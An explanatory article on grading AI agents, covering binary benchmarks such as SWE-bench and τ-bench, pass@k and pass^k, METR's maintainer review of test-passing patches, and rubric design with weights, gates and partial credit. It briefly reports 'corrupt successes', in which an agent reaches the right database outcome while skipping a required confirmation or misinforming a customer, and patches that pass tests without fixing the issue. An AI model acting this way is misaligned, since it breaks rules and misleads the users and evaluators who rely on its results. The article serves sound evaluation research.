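# Graded quality evaluation of AI agents

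## What a pass or fail result leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, together with the software that runs it. Agents repair software, handle customer requests and do research, and the people who build or buy them need to tell good ones from bad ones. They usually use a binary test, which gives the agent a task, checks the final result and records a pass or a fail. Graded evaluation keeps that check and adds scores for how well the agent reasoned and acted, how it handled change and error, and how much its work was worth after accounting for cost and delay.

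The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps its state and turns its text into actions, so any test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Each run produces a trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool replies, and an outcome, which is the state of the world, or the finished work, when the run ends. The grader, which assigns the score, can be a program, a language model or a person. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses a flight booking to distinguish trajectory from outcome. The agent's final message telling the customer that it has booked the flight is part of the trajectory, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

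### Two tests that end in pass or fail

SWE-bench is the best-known binary test for agents that write code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. An "issue" is a bug report or feature request, and a "pull request" is a proposed change, which the project's maintainers merge into the main code or send back. The team started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after the human fix and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

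The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. A program then applies the agent's change and runs the tests that the human fix had turned from fail to pass. It also runs other tests, a median of 51 per task, that check whether older functions still work. The issue counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of issues resolved. In 2023 the best model scored 1.96%. Anthropic describes a rise from 40% to more than 80% within one year on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had screened for fair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, because the old tasks are increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen them in training. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists other benchmarks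 based on SWE-bench that cover more programming languages, issues with images and longer jobs.

Customer service has no unit tests, so Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, compare databases instead. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent talks to this customer, consults a written policy and uses tools that read or change the company's records. In one retail task the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of the two is possible, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The correct final database differs from the initial one by exactly one entry, the return of the bottle to a particular credit card. The agent's messages must also contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is the product of the two checks,

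$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where each factor is 0 or 1, so a correct return with one missing figure earns nothing. The conversation can take any course it likes. This works only because the team rewrote each customer's instructions until they allowed one possible final database, in retail by running every task more than 40 times and inspecting those that rarely succeeded. The successor, τ²-bench, still decides its retail and airline tasks by the information given and the final database, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026).

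Yao and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a good episode. The agent might issue the return without asking the customer to confirm it, which the policy forbids, and the database would look the same as if it had asked. Such a run is a corrupt success, one that reaches the right outcome by breaking a rule or misinforming the user. A good run can also be marked as a failure. On a τ²-bench task, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but it received a fail.

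### One run and many

Agents are somewhat random, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another. The success rate is the share of runs that pass. For k runs of the same task, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed.

Suppose an agent succeeds on a task 60% of the time and the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of four runs succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. The chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. A programmer who can try four fixes and keep the one that works cares about pass@4, while a shop whose agent will handle the same request thousands of times should look at pass^4 or a stricter measure.

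To estimate these from data, an evaluator runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and averages over tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

Averaging over tasks has a large effect on pass^8 because tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-4o, the best model in the original τ-bench experiments, had a success rate of 61% in retail. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. It was actually just under 25%, because GPT-4o passed some easy tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Newer agents have higher success rates, but their results are clustered in the same way. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran each model three times on 21 programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of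 its 63 runs and solved 20 tasks at least once. Three of its five failures were therefore on a single task, and it passed 18 or 19 tasks all three times.

Pass^k measures consistency, which a single success rate leaves out. But it repeats the same yes-or-no check, so it doesn't measure how good each passing result is.

### What maintainers thought of the passes

How much a pass is worth is partly an empirical question. To study it, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, recruited four active maintainers, who decide whether to accept changes to their projects. Two were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, and together they covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by agents running on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

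The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of their projects as they stood at the time. METR did not tell them who had written each change, though they could sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code has recognizable patterns and the current versions of the projects already included the human fixes. For each change, they decided whether to accept it or request revisions, gave the main reason, and estimated how close it was to acceptable, from 0 to 100%. In the main analysis, METR counted any change that failed the automated tests as one the maintainers would also have rejected. A side check on 27 issues found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

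METR also measured how inconsistent reviewers are by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. An agent whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. The two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on roughly 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged their work on roughly 23%. METR reports that about half of the test-passing changes would not be merged, even allowing for noise.

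The 68% baseline is a weak point because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's error bars leave out its uncertainty. Sampling error alone would allow a true figure anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points at 55% and grow to about 30 at 81%, so its size is uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't tell how much of the 43 reflects that person's severity.

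METR tested whether the maintainers were rejecting changes over the last details. It replaced acceptance with a softer criterion, which a change met if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to acceptance. About 85% of the human changes met this criterion. The agents' adjusted scores were still roughly half of their test scores, so fussiness about the last details cannot be the main explanation for the gap.

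Maintainers rejected changes for three reasons: the code was poor quality (wordy or inconsistent with the project's conventions), it broke other code, or it did not fix the problem in the issue even though it passed the tests. These problems need different remedies. SWE-bench was not designed to measure style, so complaints about style mean only that the score covers less than a reader might assume. But when a change passes the tests without fixing the bug, the tests are inadequate even for their intended purpose. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more that did not fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on its predecessor mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

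METR also used the scores to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates deserve less weight than the 24-point figure because they require extrapolation beyond most of the tasks. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. This finding deserves less weight too, because the difference is not statistically significant when only the leading model of each period is counted.

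METR cautions that the study does not establish a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally read the review and try again. Better instructions might also remove many of the complaints. The maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks, though METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The study used one benchmark and one scaffold, and its newest model dates from September 2025. The Decoder pointed out in *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* that stronger models were already in use when the study appeared.

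Nobody seems to have repeated it with the models of 2026. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post about METR's data, made the same complaint but then concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year, a stronger claim than that data supports. Counting real merges on GitHub would be easier, but whether a pull request is merged doesn't depend only on the agent's work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 717 agent-written pull requests. Some were rejected because of a project's workflow rather than any fault of the agent, and some successes depended on reviewers who gave feedback or finished the code themselves.

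*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects, with criteria for what they would merge. Some criteria are blockers, and failing any of these sets the score to zero. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in June 2026, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. In one task, the agent had to route every warning message through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. A user would see the same text, and a test of behaviour would pass. The code still fails one of the maintainer's blocking criteria, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of the warning.

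These scores can't be compared directly with METR's, because programs and language models applied the criteria, no maintainer reviewed the changes blind, and there was no human baseline. Cognition's public leaderboard now shows version 2.0 of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

*Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a November 2026 benchmark that tested much newer models in a simulated software company where 26 colleagues held scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. Part of that gap may arise because an agent can pass most of the tests in every assignment without completing any. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that the problem ended with the models of 2025.

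### When pass or fail is enough

Binary tests are still worth keeping. They are cheap to run once someone has written the task. Comparing two databases costs almost nothing, and a whole τ-bench retail run in 2024 cost 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer. FrontierCode, by contrast, needed more than 40 hours of a maintainer's time per task. Binary tests are also repeatable, because a program gives the same outcome the same mark every time, whereas METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once merged. The results are hard to dispute, because anyone who doubts a fail can rerun the test and look at the line or record that caused it.

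Pass or fail checks on the outcome also let the agent choose its own method. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent made specific tool calls in a set order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designer did not think of.

A binary test is enough when its author can fully specify the right end state, when that state would show everything a user could object to, and when the candidates differ little in cost and speed. Regression testing often meets these conditions. A team that has changed its scaffold wants to know whether the agent still passes tasks that it should pass almost every time, and a fail is enough to alert the team to a problem. Binary scores are also good enough while agents perform poorly. When the best model resolved 2% of issues, there was no need to grade the elegance of its code. METR does not object to using benchmarks to compare models,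 only to assuming that a model that scores 60% will resolve 60% of real issues.

### What graded evaluation adds

Where those conditions fail, graded evaluation scores three further qualities.

**Reasoning and conduct** covers how well the agent's steps follow from what it had learned so far, and whether it kept to the rules and told the user the truth. A pass can reveal little of this. When Yao and colleagues removed the shop's policy from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's success rate in retail fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its passes evidently came from common sense rather than from reading the rules. In the airline tasks, where the rules are harder to guess, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

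**Adaptive behaviour** is how an agent responds when a tool fails, a customer changes her mind or one of its own earlier steps turns out to be wrong. It includes whether the agent notices the problem and whether it then revises its plan, asks for help or stops. A binary test gives zero both to a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, and to one that goes wrong at the first step. An evaluator can distinguish the two by reading their trajectories. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now reads trajectories alongside success rates, partly because bugs sometimes hinder an agent during a test, and its success rate then understates what it can do.

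**Delivered value** is what the work is worth to the person who receives it, after accounting for the cost of producing it, the wait, and any later repairs. In the Rails comparison by Kryukov and Petrov, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both passed 58 of 63 runs, but Fable cost $75 for the full set and took a median of 5.4 minutes per run, while Opus cost $120 and took 9.7 minutes. The difference in cost can be much larger. On a November 2026 leaderboard from the Kotlin programming language, GPT-6 Astra resolved 70.7% of tasks at $3.13 each, and GPT-6.1 Sol resolved 70.0% at $0.55 each.

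Later repairs are harder to see because they happen after the result is recorded. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracks 6,774 agent-written changes after they were merged and finds that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human changes in the same projects. Almost nothing at merge time showed which changes would need one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the intended gain. For 28 of the changes, the accompanying tests could be run against the old, slower code, and in 17 of those cases the tests passed there too.

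## Writing the criteria and turning them into a score

A single yes-or-no check can't score reasoning, adaptation and value, so evaluators write a rubric (a list of criteria with rules for scoring each one). A grader applies the rubric to every run. A language model used as the grader is called an LLM judge.

### From a decision to a list of criteria

The evaluator first has to settle which decision the score will inform. Suppose a shop wants to know whether its agent can issue refunds without a clerk checking each one. It needs a score that can't be high if the agent refunds the wrong person. If the shop only wanted to choose between two versions of the scaffold, a weakness common to both would matter less and small differences in quality would matter more. The same runs can therefore need different rubrics for different decisions. *ReproScore* (2026), a scheme for rating how reproducible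 research software is, allows for this by letting each community keep its own weights and thresholds in a named, versioned file that others can cite. Scores are comparable when they use the same version.

The shop then lists what a competent clerk would check: whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity, refunded the right amount, described the refund policy accurately, answered the customer's questions and avoided redundant steps. The task's wording is a poor source for this list because experts also expect things that nobody asks for. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 101 research requests and 2,593 criteria, which took more than 2,800 hours of human work. One expert drafted each request and its criteria, a second worked through them with the first, and a third made the final adjustments. Some criteria cover points that the request leaves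 out but a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. When three commercial research agents tried the requests in 2025, 45–50% of their failures involved unstated requirements or the synthesis of sources. A rubric that only restated each request would have missed many of these failures.

Broad items on the list should be split into narrower ones. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built *PaperBench*, a benchmark that asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers. They divided each requirement until they judged that an expert who knew the paper could check it in under 15 minutes. For the refund agent, "communicated well" should become two criteria, because an agent can describe the policy correctly and still ignore a question.

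### One overall rating or several

An evaluator can ask for one overall rating (holistic scoring) or a separate rating for each criterion (analytic scoring). Experimental results are mixed on whether the narrower questions in analytic scoring bring an LLM judge closer to human graders.

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with human graders on school essays and on chatbot answers to detailed instructions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two graders put every pair of answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On the instruction task, tau was 0.536 for GPT-4o's overall ratings and 0.464 when it answered a separate yes/no question about each instruction. When it answered all the questions in a single call, it leaned heavily towards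 "yes" and tau fell to 0.167. On the essay prompt with the most complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with people better on four of five separate traits than on the overall score. On the other two essay prompts, it agreed less well on every trait than on the overall score.

Both judges in that experiment, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found that the better approach depended on the dataset. When models scored six traits at once, the best configuration reached an agreement of only 0.321, where 1 is perfect.

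Neither experiment involved agents, but *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) cites one that did. On Odysseys, a benchmark of long web tasks, graded checkpoints reportedly agreed with humans more closely than an overall judgment of the trajectory did. Perhaps a long trajectory is harder to take in at once than an essay.

Splitting an overall score into separate criteria does not reliably improve agreement, but it makes problems easier to find. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric scoring, describes a test in which the judge's recall (the share of real cases it found) was 0.70 for brevity and 0.14 for verbosity. An overall score would have hidden this difference. Evaluators who split the score should judge each criterion in a separate call, since this beat using a single call for all criteria in most of the comparisons by Huynh and colleagues.

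### Yes/no criteria or ordered levels

Each criterion needs a scale. *Autorubric* recommends yes/no where there is a defensible threshold and ordered levels where differences of degree are meaningful. For example, a refund is either the right amount or not, so yes/no is suitable. A statement of policy can be false, incomplete or accurate, so it could be scored 0, 1 or 2.

Sharma and colleagues make the most direct comparison of the two formats. Nine human experts and three LLM judges marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (which averages accuracy over the grades), was 0.53–0.57 with these three grades and 0.72–0.76 with only two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without better separating good reports from bad ones.

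That conclusion is too strong. If the grades were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.33 with three grades and 0.5 with two, so some of the rise comes simply from having fewer grades. The two-grade version also counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removed every disagreement between those two grades. The three research agents ranked in the same order with either format.

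Other studies found good agreement between judges and humans with each format. In *PRBench* (2025), which uses yes/no criteria for professional questions, the better judges agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.60 between judge and expert and 0.589 between experts. *FinTrace* (2026) scored the trajectories of financial agents from 1 to 5 and reports kappas of 0.631 to 0.857 between its judge and the human consensus. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of agents that respond to computer break-ins, reports 0.94 for ordered scores, though with a single human expert. These higher numbers don't show that levels work better than yes/no criteria, because *FinTrace* and *SecRespond* use a weighted kappa, which treats a miss by one level as a small error, while every miss on a yes/no criterion counts in full.

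The length of the scale seems to matter less than the kind of thing being judged. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when two sets of graders give the same scores to the same items. Agreement was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100. But on the 0–5 scale alone, it ranged from 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing to 0.517 for open-ended chatbot answers. Because raters could give fractions, the experiment compared ranges of numbers and did not test how many distinct levels a grader can tell apart.

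In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), LLM judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other on a rubric whose criterion graders could verify, but only 58% and 66% as much on two subjective rubrics. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), a study of physics exams, agreement was higher for criteria tied to explicit evidence than for those that required interpretation. Evaluators would probably gain more from deciding what a grader should look for in the trajectory than from choosing between three levels and five.

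### Anchors

An anchor is a description or example that defines one level of a scale. Many official rubrics have weak anchors. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reproduces an essay form on which a 4 shows "adequate mastery", a 3 "developing mastery" and a 2 "little mastery". Two careful graders could use these descriptions and give the same essay different scores. The study's method turns the form into four traits with score anchors, 20 checklist items, and rules about what counts as evidence.

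For the refund agent's statement of policy, usable anchors might read:

- **2:** everything the agent tells the customer about the policy is true, and it mentions every condition that affects this refund.
- **1:** nothing is false, but the agent omits a condition that affects this refund.
- **0:** at least one statement is false.

Examples are most useful when they fall close to the boundary between two labels. Microsoft's guide to custom graders includes a rubric for an agent that answers employees' HR questions. Its examples of a compliant reply and an unprofessional one both describe how the department looks into a concern and then decides what to do. They differ only in tone, which shows the grader where professional language ends. Microsoft reports accuracy above 98% over 540 conversations when instructions and labels were clear and did not overlap, but this is a vendor's figure for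 its own product.

Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with human graders rose by 1 to 4 points when their criteria included short examples. When they had a language model rewrite the criteria with added qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points. They suspect that the rewriting shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis. A person should therefore check any machine-written anchor against the original intention.

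A model answer can help a judge more than descriptions of levels. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, removed parts of the rubrics for 12 exam questions and had six LLM judges grade the same answers again. Agreement among the judges barely changed when the rubrics lost their criteria and levels but kept the official answer (0.880 before, 0.888 after). Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement to 0.628 and raised scores by an average of 7.4% of full marks. Agreement among judges doesn't establish that they agree with experts, and exam questions have official answers, while many agent tasks allow several good results. Still, the shop should probably give its judge the correct refund and the relevant policy clauses before it writes longer descriptions of each level.

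### What an average of levels assumes

Levels are ordered, so 2 is better than 1 and 1 is better than 0. Averaging them also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 1 to 2. Most rubrics leave this assumption unstated, but the essay form in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* makes it explicit by treating the distance between adjacent grades as equal.

The assumption can decide which agent scores higher. Suppose two agents each handle two refunds, and graders give the first agent's policy statements levels 1 and 1 and the second agent's levels 0 and 2. Both average 1. But if a false statement is far worse than an omission, an expert might value the three levels at 0, 0.8 and 1, so the first agent averages 0.8 and the second 0.5. If an omission is almost as bad as a false statement, the values might be 0, 0.2 and 1, and the same levels from the graders would put the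 second agent ahead, 0.5 to 0.2.

One remedy is to report how many runs reached each level. Another is to ask experts what each level is worth. A third is to replace the levels with yes/no criteria, such as "nothing false" and "nothing missing". This still requires a judgment about spacing, which is now made by choosing the weights. If "nothing false" has weight 2 and "nothing missing" has weight 1, a truthful but incomplete statement gets two-thirds of the credit, as if level 1 had the value 0.67. The advantage is that readers can see and dispute the weights.

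Averaging across different criteria requires still more assumptions. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent on simulated office tasks. The agent made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly and averaged 4.08 out of 5 for completing the workflow, but only a small share of its runs scored high on every measure. An employer couldn't learn from a single average of those figures that the agent usually gets the broad plan right and often gets details wrong.

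For this reason *From a Student's Question to the Half-Derivative* (2026), a paper on mathematics teaching, recommends reporting the list of scores without a total until someone has shown that the criteria measure one thing. In its example, two students who both total 10 points over seven criteria need different help, because one calculates correctly but can't explain part of the method, while the other understands the construction but makes errors in algebra.

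### Weights and gates

A shop that must decide whether to use the agent will usually want a single score anyway. It can get one by giving each criterion a weight, which expresses its importance, and by choosing gates, which work like the blockers in FrontierCode: failing one sets the whole score to zero. With $s_i$ for the score on criterion $i$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ for its weight, the total is

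$$S = G \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $G$ is 1 if the run passes every gate and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shop makes the identity check a gate, sets the other weights as follows, and scores three runs. Levels 0, 1 and 2 count as 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Criterion | Weight | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | gate | skipped | passed | passed |
| Correct amount (yes/no) | 4 | yes | yes | no |
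| Accurate policy statement (0–2) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Questions answered (0–2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No redundant steps (0–2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Score without the gate** | | **1.00** | **0.75** | **0.60** |
| **Score with the gate** | | **0** | **0.75** | **0.60** |

Run B, for example, earns 4 points for the amount, 1.5 for the policy statement, 2 for the answers and none for economy of steps, for a total of 7.5 out of 10. A binary test of the amount would pass A and B and fail C. It would not distinguish A, which may have paid an impostor, from B, which paid the right customer but gave an incomplete explanation.

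Without the gate, the score is compensatory: strengths on some criteria offset weaknesses on others. That suits policy statements and redundant steps, because a customer may reasonably accept a little more of one fault in exchange for less of another. It doesn't suit the identity check, because courtesy can't make up for sending money to a stranger.

Some rubrics use a heavy penalty instead of a gate. Sharma and colleagues give each criterion a weight from −5 to 5. They add up the weights of the criteria a report meets, counting half the weight for partial satisfaction, and divide by the total positive weight. Weights of 4 and 5, positive or negative, mark mandatory criteria. If the shop gave a skipped identity check a weight of −5, run A would score (10 − 5)/10, or 0.50. A possible payment to an impostor would then look only slightly worse than run C's arithmetic error. Sharma and colleagues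 note that a report with an overall score of 60% could have dangerous gaps or only lack polish. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, likewise includes budget limits and safety red lines in its weighted checks, so passing other checks can partly make up for a breach.

Gates also magnify grading errors, because one wrong failure reduces a run's whole score to zero. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of compliant runs at each of four gates, and the errors are independent, about 19% of fully compliant runs get zero. The shop should reserve gates for rules so important that breaking one should fail the whole run, and preferably for those that a program can check in the logs. A zero also hides how good the rest of the run was, so it helps to report the ungated score beside the gate's result. Checking gates first can save effort. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering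 in Measurement* (2026) has its essay judge check the conditions for a score of 0, such as a blank or copied response, before it considers any other score.

### What happens when the weights change

The weights in the refund rubric are opinions, and other competent people might choose different ones. IBM's rubric tool for agents uses no weights. It marks each criterion pass or fail and takes the plain average. If the shop gave its four criteria equal weight, B would fall to 0.63 and C would rise to 0.75, so C would score higher than B despite paying the wrong amount.

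The shop can find the weight at which B and C would change places. B loses 1.5 points for its policy statement and 1 for redundant steps, while C loses only the points assigned to the correct amount. With the other weights fixed, B leads whenever the correct amount is worth more than 2.5 points. Few shops would give it less weight than that, so B's lead over C is fairly secure. B's score of 0.75 is less secure, because it assumes that an incomplete policy statement deserves half credit. B would score 0.66 with 20% credit and 0.84 with 80%, so a shop that required 0.70 would reject B at 20% and accept it at 80%.

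Huynh and colleagues combined essay traits without weights. They counted one essay as better than another only if it was at least as good on every trait and better on at least one, a test known as Pareto dominance. On the refund runs, neither B nor C dominates the other, so their ranking depends on the weights. If one agent dominates another, changing the weights can't change their order. However, dominance leaves many pairs unranked, and disagreement on a single criterion can undo it.

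### Partial credit on long tasks

Early agents rarely finished work that takes hours or days, so evaluators gave them partial credit for the parts they completed. The simplest scoring method, used in *The Agent's First Day* (2026), takes the share of checkpoints passed in each task and averages it across tasks. PaperBench and TheAgentCompany use more complex methods.

Each PaperBench task gives the agent a machine-learning paper and asks it to write code from scratch that reproduces the results. The rubric is a tree. At the top is the whole replication, below it are the paper's main contributions, and further divisions end in "leaves", which are single requirements that the grader marks pass or fail. The 20 papers have 8,316 leaves between them. Every other node gets the weighted average of the nodes directly below it,

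$$S_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c S_c}{\sum_c w_c},$$

and the calculation works upwards until it reaches the top.

For example, a paper might have two contributions, weighted 2 and 1. Each has three leaves: the code exists (weight 1), the code runs (weight 1) and the result matches the paper (weight 2). An agent meets every criterion except matching the first contribution's result. The first contribution scores 2/4, the second scores 1, and the whole paper scores (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/3, or 0.67. The failed leaf lowers the total by a third because its share of the score is the product of the shares along its branch, 2/3 × 2/4.

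In the tree, the people who wrote the rubric choose how much each branch counts, so a branch's share of the score doesn't depend on how many leaves it has. The rubric for one of the papers has 1,963 leaves, of which 1,815 check that some piece of an experiment ran and only 22 check the results. If every leaf counted equally, execution would make up 92% of the score.

PaperBench also has gates, though Starace and colleagues don't use that name. Before grading, they run the agent's master script on a fresh machine. Without that script, an agent scores zero on every leaf that concerns execution or results, but it can still earn credit for code. Using a banned resource, such as the original researchers' code, sets the whole score to zero, which happened in 10 of 646 runs. *PaperBenchX* (2026), which covers other sciences, also limits the penalty for a missing file to the leaves that depend on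 it.

Where the points come from matters as much as the total. Starace and colleagues found that o1 scored 43.4% when graded only on the rubric's code leaves, but 24.4% on the full rubric with the same scaffold. Writing code that looks right was evidently much easier than getting it to reproduce a result. *PaperBenchX* therefore gives separate scores for modelling, execution and validation. It also reports the average partial score and applies a strict threshold, which a task meets only if it scores above 0.9.

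Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, gave more weight to finishing. Their agents do 175 office and programming tasks in a simulated software company. Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points, and the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p}{m} + F\right),$$

where the agent has earned $p$ points out of a maximum of $m$, and $F$ is 1 if it passes every checkpoint and 0 if it misses any. An agent with four of five points scores 0.40, and the fifth point takes it to 1.00. An unfinished task can never reach 0.5. If the shop used this formula for refunds and kept its gate, run B would drop from 0.75 to 0.375 and run C from 0.60 to 0.30.

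The completion bonus reflects a judgment about how much unfinished work is worth. It makes sense when someone would have to redo most of an incomplete task, but less so when a colleague could finish it in a minute. The bonus also makes the average score harder to interpret. In the original tests, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%, most of which came from the tasks it completed. The formula implies that it earned about 48% of the available points overall, but only about 26% on the tasks it didn't complete.

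These first results are now dated. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, and the best PaperBench score in the main experiment of April 2025 was 21.0%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer rubrics still follow both designs, but copying them takes a lot of work. A PaperBench rubric took many tens of hours of work with one of the paper's original authors, and TheAgentCompany took about 3,000 person-hours in all. Models at the time could not reliably write a whole PaperBench rubric.

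### Trying the rubric on real runs

Before relying on a rubric, the shop should score some runs whose quality it already knows. Lin graded an empty answer sheet and a sheet of official answers along with the others. The empty sheet got zero all 432 times, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. Xu and colleagues required proof that a correctly completed task earned full points, and a second person checked whether each checkpoint's value matched its importance. For the refund agent, the shop can score a conversation that an experienced clerk handled perfectly and one in which the agent did nothing. Under the table above, the run in which the agent did nothing would earn points for "no redundant steps", so that criterion should count only after the agent has issued a refund.

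The criteria need a similar check. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) mixes impostors in with the real criteria, such as generic statements about quality or criteria from a neighbouring field, and rates how relevant each one is to the task's objectives. If the impostors are rated as highly as the real criteria, the rubric is not specific to the task.

Trial runs also reveal overlapping criteria. Suppose the shop already has a criterion about the policy statement and adds another, "explains the refund rules correctly", with weight 3. Both measure the same thing, so the policy now counts for 6 points out of 13. Runs B and C then tie at 9 points each, although neither agent behaved differently. If the scores on two criteria nearly always rise and fall together in the trial runs, the criteria probably need merging. Categories can overlap as well. Under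 Microsoft's personnel rubric, the grader labels a reply by its most severe violation, with privacy ranked first, then speculation, then advice. The ranking omits unprofessional tone, so it is unclear how to label a reply that is both speculative and rude.

When two people score the same runs and repeatedly disagree at the same boundary between levels, those levels are too vague. Yes/no criteria have this problem too, because graders must decide whether partial fulfilment counts. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that LLM judges were stricter than experts about whether a criterion was met, probably because judges and experts interpreted partial fulfilment differently. The rubric can settle this by stating whether "most of the questions" satisfies a criterion that says "the questions".

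Rubrics that only add points tend to reward length, since every extra paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion. In *ResearchRubrics*, longer reports from two of the three agents scored somewhat higher (correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28). Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected useful content or a preference for long reports. Lin found a much stronger correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 among answers to the same exam question, but a comparison across writers showed no advantage for length. A correlation alone therefore can't show whether a rubric rewards padding. The shop can test for this by adding true but useless sentences to a few conversations and scoring them again. If the scores rise, the rubric needs a criterion that deducts points for irrelevant material.

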